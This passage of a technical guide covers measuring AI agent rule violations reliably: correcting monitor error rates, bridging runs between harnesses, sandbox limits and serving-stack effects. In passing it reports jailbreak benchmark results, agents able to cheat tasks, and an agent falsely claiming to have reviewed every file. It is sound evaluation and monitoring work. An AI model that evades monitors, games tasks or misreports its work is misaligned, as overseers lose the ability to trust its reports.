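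In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and c from a limited number of runs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var(r) ≈ [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − r)²c(1 − c)/n₀ + r²s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s + c − 1)².

Here n is the number of runs in the evaluation, n₀ the number of labelled compliant runs and n₁ the number of labelled violating runs. With n = 1,000 and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the old adapter and 1.4 for the new one. If the two estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The evaluator has removed the 1.1-point bias but still cannot reliably detect a real change smaller than about four points.

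Labelling 400 more compliant runs lowers the old adapter's standard error from 1.6 to 1.3 points, while labelling 400 more violating runs leaves it at about 1.6. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, with about ten runs of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two. If the old logs still exist and contain the necessary information, running the new adapter on them is better than labelling more runs, because both rates then come from the same adapter.

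The correction divides by s + c − 1, so it becomes unstable when that number is small. The number is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags violating and compliant runs equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for a language model that graded answers to biology questions. When the answers came from the model Gemma 3, it was 0.09, with a 95% interval that included zero. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the measured rate by about eleven, which makes the correction useless.

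When violations are rare, the formula can give a negative violation rate, as it does if the false-positive rate is 1% and the monitor flags only 0.5% of runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to pairs of similar review comments, sets negative results to zero. Such a zero is not evidence that the agent never breaks the rule. When flags are rare, a person can usually check all of them, which removes the false positives and leaves only the missed violations to estimate.

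Zhang and colleagues point out that when a monitor raises no alarms, the correction has nothing to scale up, and only independent labels can provide an estimate of violations. In one batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering agent, the automatic check reported no failures, while human reviewers found 23 defects.

A correction that barely changes the result can be misleading too. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to find vulnerable agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The classifier caught 82.5% of vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. Correcting for these errors moved the estimated share of vulnerable skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed skills and false alarms almost cancelled out. If only 5% of skills were vulnerable, the same classifier would flag almost 10%.

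Error rates can also differ between the agents that an evaluator wants to compare. In Fiedler's biology test, the same judge had an s + c − 1 of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate of the difference with the wrong sign. An adapter has the same weakness if it recognises the deletion tool more reliably than shell commands, because one agent may prefer the tool and another the shell. The evaluator therefore needs labelled runs from each agent before correcting a comparison between them.

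## Moving an evaluation to another harness

Replaying stored logs through a new adapter tests the adapter but not the new harness's effect on the agent, because the agent's actions are already recorded. The new harness may word the instructions differently, stop the agent sooner or give its sandbox less memory, and any of these can change how the agent acts. Suppose an evaluator moves the deletion test to a new harness, keeps the same model and serving stack, and finds that the violation rate rises from 5.0% to 6.6%. Even if both adapters are perfect, the evaluator needs new runs to find out whether the move caused the rise.

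### The bridging run

In a bridging run, the same model attempts the same tasks in the old harness and the new one, and the evaluator compares the results task by task. The evaluator should use the same monitor, and the same version of any judge, for both sets of traces. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. With the newer Mistral model as judge, 59% of the top-scoring group changed. Recalibrating the scores corrected the average but almost none of the disagreement about individual proposals. An evaluator who also has to replace the judge should therefore run both judges on the same traces, to measure the new judge's effect separately from the new harness's.

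Harbor, a framework for running agents in sandboxes, has a detailed public protocol for bridging runs, which are called parity experiments there. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors moved more than 80 benchmarks into Harbor. Before any comparison, a reference solution has to pass every task in the new harness, which shows that the tasks are solvable and the scoring works. Scripted violations and compliant runs can serve the same purpose for a safety test.

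Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* then requires both sides to use the same agent version, model identifier, tools, prompts, parameters and time limits. The contributor runs five to ten tasks on both sides, then the full set once on both, then the full set three times on both. The contributor may not finish all three runs on one side before starting the other, because a fault discovered later would waste those runs.

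The two harnesses match if the ranges of their scores overlap. For example, violation rates of 4.6%, 5.0% and 5.5% in the old harness would match rates of 5.3%, 5.9% and 6.4% in the new one. This rule is easy to apply but weak. Six scores can fall into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those the groups don't overlap, so two identical harnesses would fail the test one time in ten. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two harnesses that really differ by the standard deviation between runs would still pass about three times in four. Extra runs can only widen the ranges, which makes the rule more lenient. The rule can catch serious porting faults, but a match doesn't prove that the difference is small.

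StrongREJECT, one of the benchmarks that moved, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests accompanied by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safeguards. The full set combines 313 requests with 39 jailbreaks. The bridging run tested a small model, GPT-5 nano, three times on 50 requests with three jailbreaks each, so it could not have revealed a fault that affected only one of the other 36 jailbreaks. Harbor also inverts the scoring, so that 1 means a safe refusal. If old and new scores were charted together without conversion, the safest models would look like the most dangerous.

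### A paired test on 1,000 scenarios

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 deletion scenarios once in each harness, with these results:

| | Violation in the new harness | No violation in the new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in the old harness | 38 | 12 |
| No violation in the old harness | 28 | 922 |

The old rate is 50 in 1,000 and the new rate is 66 in 1,000. Only the 40 scenarios whose result changed carry information about the difference. If the harness had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 is then:

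p = 2 × P(at least 28 heads in 40 tosses) = 2 × 0.0083 ≈ 0.017.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) recommends for comparing two systems on the same yes-or-no items. The test remains valid even if the agent acts differently on two attempts at the same scenario, because randomness alone is equally likely to change the result in either direction. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 50 in 1,000 with 66 in 1,000 would get a p-value of about 0.13 and probably miss the effect.

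The test indicates that the harness made a difference, but not whether the difference is small enough to ignore. For that, the evaluator needs a margin of acceptable difference and an equivalence test, which usually consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out an increase in the rate by the margin or more, and the other does the same for a decrease. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used this method to test whether exam questions written by language models were close enough in quality to real ones.

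The two harnesses count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. Here the difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of √(40 − 16²/1,000) / 1,000, or 0.63 points, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6 points. The harnesses are equivalent with a margin of three points, even though the difference is statistically significant, but the evaluator cannot conclude that they are equivalent with a margin of two.

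An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing these results could reach either conclusion, so evaluators must choose it beforehand. The margin should depend on the decision the violation rate will inform. If a developer will not release an agent that breaks the rule in more than 10% of runs, a two-point margin around 5% is harmless, but if the limit is 6%, an error of two points could reverse the decision.

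### How many runs a comparison needs

The standard formula for the number of scenarios is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of the difference between two results. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To tell 5% from 7% with separate scenarios in each harness, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.1126, so:

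n = 7.85 × 0.1126 / 0.02² ≈ 2,210 runs in each harness.

When both harnesses run the same scenarios, σ² is the share of scenarios whose result changes, minus δ². If 3% change for the worse and 1% for the better, σ² = 0.04 − 0.0004 = 0.0396, so n falls to about 780 and the total falls from 4,420 runs to 1,560. The size of the reduction depends on how often the two harnesses' results agree. In 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

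Adapting an ordinary sample-size calculator's output to paired data by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between results can give half the correct answer. When Kotawala tried this with five tools and formulas, three gave 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028, because their output covered the variance of only one of the two sets of results.

Showing that two harnesses are equivalent can take more runs than detecting a difference. If the results of 4% of scenarios change, half in each direction, about 860 scenarios are needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within two percentage points. For a margin of one point, about 3,400 are needed.

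All these figures assume that scenarios are independent. If an evaluator has generated 1,000 scenarios from 50 templates, a harness fault may affect all 20 variants of a template at once, so the data contain less information than 1,000 independent scenarios would. Kotawala re-examined the gaps between nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking of a knowledge test. Four gaps were too small for the test to resolve when the analysis treated questions as independent, and this rose to six when it allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject.

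### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

The fullest public example of a harness move comes from METR, a research group that measures how well AI agents can work on their own, not how safe they are. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports the group's move from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect. METR's main figure is a model's 50% time horizon, the time humans need for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time.

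METR first ran five models on its original tasks in both harnesses:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

Every Inspect figure lay within the confidence interval for the same model under Vivaria. This is weak evidence of agreement because the intervals were very wide. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes. Much of that width reflects uncertainty about which tasks belong in the test, which largely cancels out when both harnesses run the same tasks.

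METR therefore also compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR suspects that they were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, which changed along with the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, but its task scores did not differ significantly. A horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the results, so changes on a few influential tasks can shift it a lot.

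The effect also differed in direction between models, so a bridging run with one model cannot provide a conversion factor for the rest. If METR had bridged only with GPT-4o and scaled every other model's old result down by 35%, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been less accurate.

At the same time, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. To separate the effect of these changes from that of the move, it ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses. The results were nearly equal. GPT-4o's result was 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119.

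The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes under Vivaria and by 41 under Inspect. On the new tasks, changing the harness made a difference of only three minutes. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation accounted for most of the changes in its published estimates, and the new infrastructure for a relatively small share. It could not have separated these causes if it had run only the old tasks in the old harness and the new tasks in the new one.

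A bridging run also has to happen while the old harness and the old model are both still available, or the evaluator can't connect the two sets of results. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, partly because some were no longer available. Two of the new estimates come from Vivaria, where METR ran the new tasks before the developers retired the models.

Results can also shift when neither the harness nor the tasks change. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Because the mistake was in the analysis, METR could correct it without running the agents again.

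METR's near-equal results do not carry over directly to a safety evaluation. A harness can change how often an agent breaks a rule while leaving its success rate almost unchanged. For example, a harness's instruction to ask before deleting anything may barely slow the agent but prevent most unapproved deletions. Violations are also much rarer than failed tasks, so a bridging run with METR's six attempts at each of a few hundred tasks could miss a large relative change in the violation rate.

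### One benchmark name in three packages

METR compared two harnesses that scored the same tasks in the same way, but harnesses from different organisations may give the same name to different measurements. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three widely used evaluation packages. The settings were nominally the same in each, with 300 questions, no worked examples and no randomness in the model's output.

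| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM-lite | Inspect | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | Not available | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

The packages scored different things on TruthfulQA. lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each possible answer. Inspect labels the answers with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM-lite joins the question and answers in a third format and ranks the results. A model might give a popular myth the highest probability as a continuation of the question, but give the correct answer's letter the highest probability when the prompt lists all the options. It would then fail the question in lm-evaluation-harness and pass it in Inspect.

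Each package also drew its own 300 questions. Random differences between the draws would typically produce a gap of about four points, so they cannot explain the 21.7-point gap. The prompts and chat formats also differed, and Li and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed without rewriting the tasks inside the packages.

The packages used a different φ in the formula for the violation rate, under the same name. The deletion test could have the same problem. Two harnesses could both report a "destructive-action rate" when one counts attempted deletions and the other completed ones, or when one reports violations per run and the other per action. A shared specification prevents this by stating exactly which events count and what the denominator is. If both harnesses send their event records to the same monitor, any remaining difference must come from the adapters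 or the runs.

Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after porting their benchmarks. They advise authors to separate the specification of a task from the harness that runs it, and to write down every assumption about prompts and scoring. They often found such assumptions only in code. For example, the grader for SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, silently rejected correct solutions whose files did not end with a newline character.

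Evaluations that share a specification of what to score can still rank models differently. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested three small open models on five benchmarks in a single harness. They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, which gave 48 configurations for each of four benchmarks and 12 for the fifth. On every benchmark, changing the configuration could reverse the ranking of at least two models. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations reversed the majority ranking of one pair. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred.

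Holding the scoring method constant removed some of these reversals. On TruthfulQA, none remained among configurations that compared answer probabilities, but when the models wrote free text, up to 36% of configurations still contradicted the majority. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, the figure was 42% even with probability scoring alone. Prompts and output settings affect what the model does, so an evaluator has to keep them the same across harnesses as well as sharing the specification.

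These were compressed models with seven to nine billion parameters, and they answered questions instead of acting as agents. Larger models from the same families were less sensitive on some benchmarks but not on others. Moving from the smaller Qwen model to a 32-billion-parameter version reduced the range of XSTest scores across four configurations from 35 points to 7, but increased the TruthfulQA range from 49 points to 63. Epoch AI varied the prompts and temperature for the open model gpt-oss on a science test and got scores between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, chance could explain that spread. The effect of configuration should therefore be measured for each evaluation.

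An update to the same harness can change scores just as much. Li and colleagues fixed several faults in their own code, including one that cut off long prompts, and reran all 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration. The average changes were small, but one score moved by 51 points. A new version of a harness may therefore need a bridging run, as a new harness does.

### Resource limits in the sandbox

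Two harnesses can share tasks, prompts and scoring and still give the agent different computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Its own system stopped a sandbox as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

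Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). Sandbox failures and other infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than noise would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost four points. The avoided crashes would explain less than half of that rise even if every one had become a success. The rest came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory.

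One task, for example, required the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models began by installing several large Python libraries, which worked under generous limits, but under tight ones the sandbox ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed little memory. Tight limits therefore favour agents that use few resources. Loosening them favours agents that make good use of large resources, and above three times the recommendation the benchmark was measuring a different mix of skills.

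The effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, whose coding problems need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends specifying two resource levels for a benchmark, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the sandbox stops, and setting them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

Anthropic measured success, but resource limits could also raise or lower a violation rate. An agent short of disk space may delete files to make room, while a sandbox that stops early may end the run before the agent deletes anything. An evaluator should record a stopped run as undecided unless a violation had already occurred, and compare the number of undecided runs in the two harnesses before comparing violation rates.

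The evaluator also needs a rule for repeating failed runs. Shi and colleagues repeat a run if the infrastructure caused the failure, for example through an outage or a sandbox that did not start, but not if the agent ran out of time or refused the task. The same rule has to apply in both harnesses, or the repeats will create a difference between them. Running both harnesses at the same times of day is also sensible, because Anthropic has noticed that pass rates seem to vary with traffic on the model's servers, though it has not measured this effect.

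### Changes that cancel out in the total

Two harnesses can have the same violation rate but produce violations in different scenarios. In a capability example from Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, GPT-5.5 solved 20 of 82 difficult tasks with OpenAI's Codex and 17 with a simpler scaffold, Terminus-2. The difference was not significant (p = 0.61), but the model solved only 11 tasks with both. Similarly, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found that most differences in pass rate between three scaffolds were not significant, although token use per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40.

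Some results would change even between two runs in the same harness. To measure how many, the evaluator can run all the scenarios a second time in the old harness. If 38 results change between those two runs, then 40 changes between the old and new harnesses is not an unusual total, though a split of 28 in one direction and 12 in the other may still be unusual.

Identifying which scenarios a new harness affects takes many more runs. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) used 50 attempts per question to find reliable changes between successive GPT models. At that rate, 1,000 scenarios in two harnesses would need 100,000 runs. Repeating only the 40 scenarios whose results changed would take fewer runs. The evaluator should then judge those scenarios by the new runs alone, because the original results determined which scenarios to repeat and so exaggerate the difference.

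Harbor's guide sensibly recommends investigating a mismatch by first removing crashes and other errors, then reading the traces, then checking which tasks changed. If the changes are split roughly evenly between the two directions, that suggests noise, but a lopsided split suggests that the move introduced a fault. In the deletion example, the evaluator would start with the 28 new violations. If most of them come from scenarios with long instructions, the new harness may be cutting off the sentence that names the files the agent is allowed to delete. After fixing this, the evaluator would need to rerun the evaluation on both harnesses under the final configuration.

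Small differences can also add up over several moves. Some benchmarks reached Harbor through an earlier framework, which was compared first with the original and then with Harbor. If each step allows a difference of two points, the first and last versions may differ by four. An evaluator who changes harness every few months should keep one old version working and compare each new harness with both that version and its immediate predecessor.

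## Changing the hardware or serving software

The same model in the same harness can behave differently if the serving stack changes. Suppose an evaluator runs the deletion test on a model it hosts on its own servers. An engineer then moves the model to newer graphics processors (GPUs) and updates the inference engine. The approval rule, the tasks and the model's weights stay the same, but the agent sends different commands in some runs. The distribution of traces, D, may have changed even though the specification φ has not.

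### From a rounding error to a different action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, which involves many long sums. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

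The order of the additions depends on the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. To keep the whole chip busy, a kernel splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part separately and combines the results. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the split depends on the size of the kernel's input, which depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. An engine may also switch to a different kernel when the batch size changes, according to *Detent* (2026).

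The batch depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), identifies this varying load as the main reason hosted models answer identical requests differently.

A difference in the last digit usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ too. For instance, if "Should" and "Deleting" are nearly tied as the first word of an agent's next message, the difference could determine whether the agent asks the user a question or deletes something.

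This can happen even with greedy decoding, in which the engine always picks the highest-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical greedy requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs. Many evaluations instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so their results vary between runs anyway. Rounding errors then add little to the variation, and they change the violation rate only if they push the agent towards violations more often than away from them, or vice versa.

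### Hidden settings in inference engines

Inference engines also differ in ways unrelated to rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models in five engines and a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, used greedy decoding throughout, and had each engine handle one request at a time to exclude the effects of batching. The largest gap in scores was 16.6 percentage points, on a set of school maths problems where a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in the reference implementation and 61.9% in the engine Ollama.

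Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of this gap. Ollama added a hidden marker to the start of each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. The gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap.

Smaller differences remain after an evaluator matches the settings. Many engines save their calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them for later requests, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Turning off this reuse changed scores on a science test unpredictably, up or down, by as much as 3.5 points, or seven of its 198 questions.

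Changing the GPU mattered less than changing the engine. When Pape and colleagues repeated the maths test for two models on another type of NVIDIA GPU, no engine's score moved by more than one point, while the gap between engines was 17.2 points. They did not test chips from other manufacturers.

The choice of engine also affected safety. The success rate of jailbreaks against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The model was vulnerable in any case, with about 52% of attacks succeeding in vLLM, a popular engine. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all attacks in every engine.

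Matching the engines' settings is an easy first step in any comparison. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) attributes about 39% of the variation between default set-ups to the engine itself. The rest came from random sampling and each engine's default generation settings, both of which an evaluator can control.

### Chat templates and lost tool calls

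A chat template turns a conversation into the single text that a model reads, with markers to show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case in which the template for the model Kimi K2 was incompatible with vLLM's engine. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 produced 1,286 valid tool calls on the service run by its developer, Moonshot AI, and 218 in vLLM.

There were three faults. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. It also converted empty messages into a format that the template copied into the prompt as stray code. Its parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's text, discarded calls whose identifiers had an unexpected form. After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

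The remaining difference was that in vLLM the model sometimes called tools that were not listed in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can produce. An evaluator testing a rule against using unauthorised tools could therefore find violations in vLLM but not in Moonshot's service.

Serving faults can also make an agent look safer than it is. If the parser discards a model's call to the deletion tool, the file survives and the violation rate falls. Tang and Zheng (2026) found in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* that Ollama rejected every tool-enabled request to two families of small models, so the models never ran. The harness logged each rejection as an ordinary message without a tool call, so someone doing a simple analysis of the log would have concluded that the models chose not to use tools. Another engine, llama.cpp,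 accepted the same requests for the same weights.

The adapter should therefore record a failed request as a separate event, so that the monitor can treat the run like one that a sandbox stopped early.

### Refusals under batching

An evaluator can correct a bad default, but batching is part of normal operation. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching changes a model's refusals. Kadadekar sent the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32, using greedy decoding, and compared the labels given to the answers. Some prompts tested safety, for example with a harmful request, and others tested capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning.

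The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Labels changed in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of capability cases, which suggested that refusals were especially fragile. However, the automatic scorer had often counted reworded refusals as changes in behaviour. A manual review of 63 candidate cases found only 17 genuine changes, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. This figure is approximate because there was only one reviewer.

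A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety to suffer more than capability. Depending on the model, between 0.00% and 2.39% of safety labels changed. Of the changes with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. These figures come from automatic scoring, so they probably include some false changes.

The more often batching changed the text of a model's answers in any way, the more fragile the model tended to be (a correlation of 0.91). The type of safety training did not predict fragility. An evaluator can measure how often the text changes without labelling any answers, so it takes little effort to find out which models need closer testing.

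Kadadekar then reran 55 cases whose labels had changed. 22 labels changed again with vLLM's standard kernels. No labels or text changed with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is strong evidence that the standard kernels caused the changes in that version of vLLM on that GPU.

Batch-invariant kernels can be slower. *CoRun* (2026) measured a delay in every type of operation it tested, although *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model, describes kernels with minimal overhead. An evaluator should use batch-invariant kernels for the main evaluation only if the deployed product does, because otherwise the evaluation tests a serving stack that no user will encounter. They are still useful for diagnosis, because a difference that persists with them must have a cause other than batching.

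A separate experiment tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters. It found no overall effect, but could only have detected a change of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with more data.

These were small models answering single prompts, whereas an agent makes many decisions in a run. If each of 50 decisions independently had a 0.16% chance of changing, about 8% of runs (1 − 0.9984⁵⁰) would contain at least one change. Not every change would affect the verdict.

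### The noise floor

To tell whether an upgrade changed the agent's behaviour, an evaluator needs to know the noise floor, which is how much results vary when nobody has changed anything. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured it for two related models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to decide whether an agent should call a tool. They compared it with the effect of quantization, which stores a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. The table shows how many of 2,400 choices changed.

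| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (restart of llama.cpp) | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (restart of vLLM) | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Restarting vLLM with identical settings changed up to 0.9% of choices. The rate depended on the model and the precision, so a noise floor measured for one version of a model does not apply to another. The llama.cpp result, 0 changes in 2,400, is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%.

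One restart is not enough to measure the noise floor. When the researchers compared three instances of the larger model's 4-bit version, two pairs each differed in 22 choices and the third in only 4. An evaluator who compared only the third pair would have underestimated the noise by a factor of more than five. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend restarting several times and reporting the largest difference.

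The kernel result shows how easily a serving stack can change by accident. The software library chose a kernel based on which optional packages it could load, and the version in this experiment did not report its choice. Installing a package for another purpose could therefore change the model's answers.

An average can hide most of these changes. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model got 436 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, but it also corrected 430 of the original's errors, so its accuracy barely changed. The evaluator should therefore compare results scenario by scenario, as after a change of harness.

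The experiment used one type of device, and a changed choice from a fixed list cannot lead to further changes as a changed agent action can. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite an experiment by Patodiya in which the engine's reuse of saved calculations changed the course of 37.4% of repeated agent runs with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Many of those runs may still have ended with the same verdict.

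### The same open model from different providers

Evaluators often use a hosted service, where they control none of these settings. Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) reports a comparison of providers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On a mathematics competition, the model scored 93.3% with most providers, 80.0% on Microsoft Azure and 36.7% with a provider that served a compressed version. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that did not apply the setting for how long the model should reason. The score on Azure rose to 93.3% within days of the fix.

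Differences between providers persist in 2026. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files that contained planted defects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the defects on Baidu's servers and 42% on Novita's. In 23 of 50 runs on Baidu and 19 of 50 on Novita, it falsely claimed to have read every file, but this difference is small enough to be chance.

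A judge's verdicts can also depend on the provider. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), gpt-oss-120b judged the same cases through two providers, with identical prompts and greedy decoding. The verdicts agreed in only 217 of 279 cases (78%). Between the two providers, 28 verdicts changed from a definite answer to "conflicting" and 5 changed the other way. Changing a judge's provider can therefore alter φ, as replacing the judge would.

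Providers can also differ in how much text they accept. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that services with the same model name differed in context length, error messages and tool interfaces. The paper did not compare answer quality, but if a service cuts off a long conversation, the agent may lose the message listing the files it is allowed to delete.

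### Tests that verify a provider

For an open model, an evaluator can compare the provider with a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that works as follows:

1. The provider generates an answer with greedy decoding or with a random seed that the evaluator knows.
2. The evaluator feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the trusted copy.
3. At each position, the evaluator checks which token the trusted copy would have chosen.
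4. If the tokens differ, the evaluator measures how far the provider's token fell short of the trusted copy's choice.

An honest provider matched more than 98% of tokens, and the mismatches were mostly near-ties. A provider that secretly used 4-bit weights produced larger gaps, which the method detected almost perfectly from 300 tokens. To set the alarm threshold, the evaluator first runs the test on several acceptable set-ups to measure how much deviation is normal. Small deviations were harder to detect when the evaluator and the provider used different GPUs.

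Moonshot released a set of checks with its model Kimi K2.6 after finding widespread differences between its own service and others. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the checks cover decoding settings, image processing, long answers, tool calls and a full coding task. Running them all takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Passing shows that a provider runs the model much as its developer does, but not that the model is safe.

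Closed models are harder to verify because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare them with. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes a provider could make without the customer noticing, such as using a smaller model, lower numerical precision, a shorter context or a reduced reasoning budget. It proposes cryptographic proofs of what the provider ran. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers rarely publish version identifiers, so a customer who notices a change often cannot tell whether it came from the model, the safety policy or the serving stack.

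### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

A developer that controls the whole stack can also miss such changes. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how traffic was distributed made such misrouting far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky": later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent problems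 while others had none.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers and some code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days, and Sonnet 4 for about a week until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

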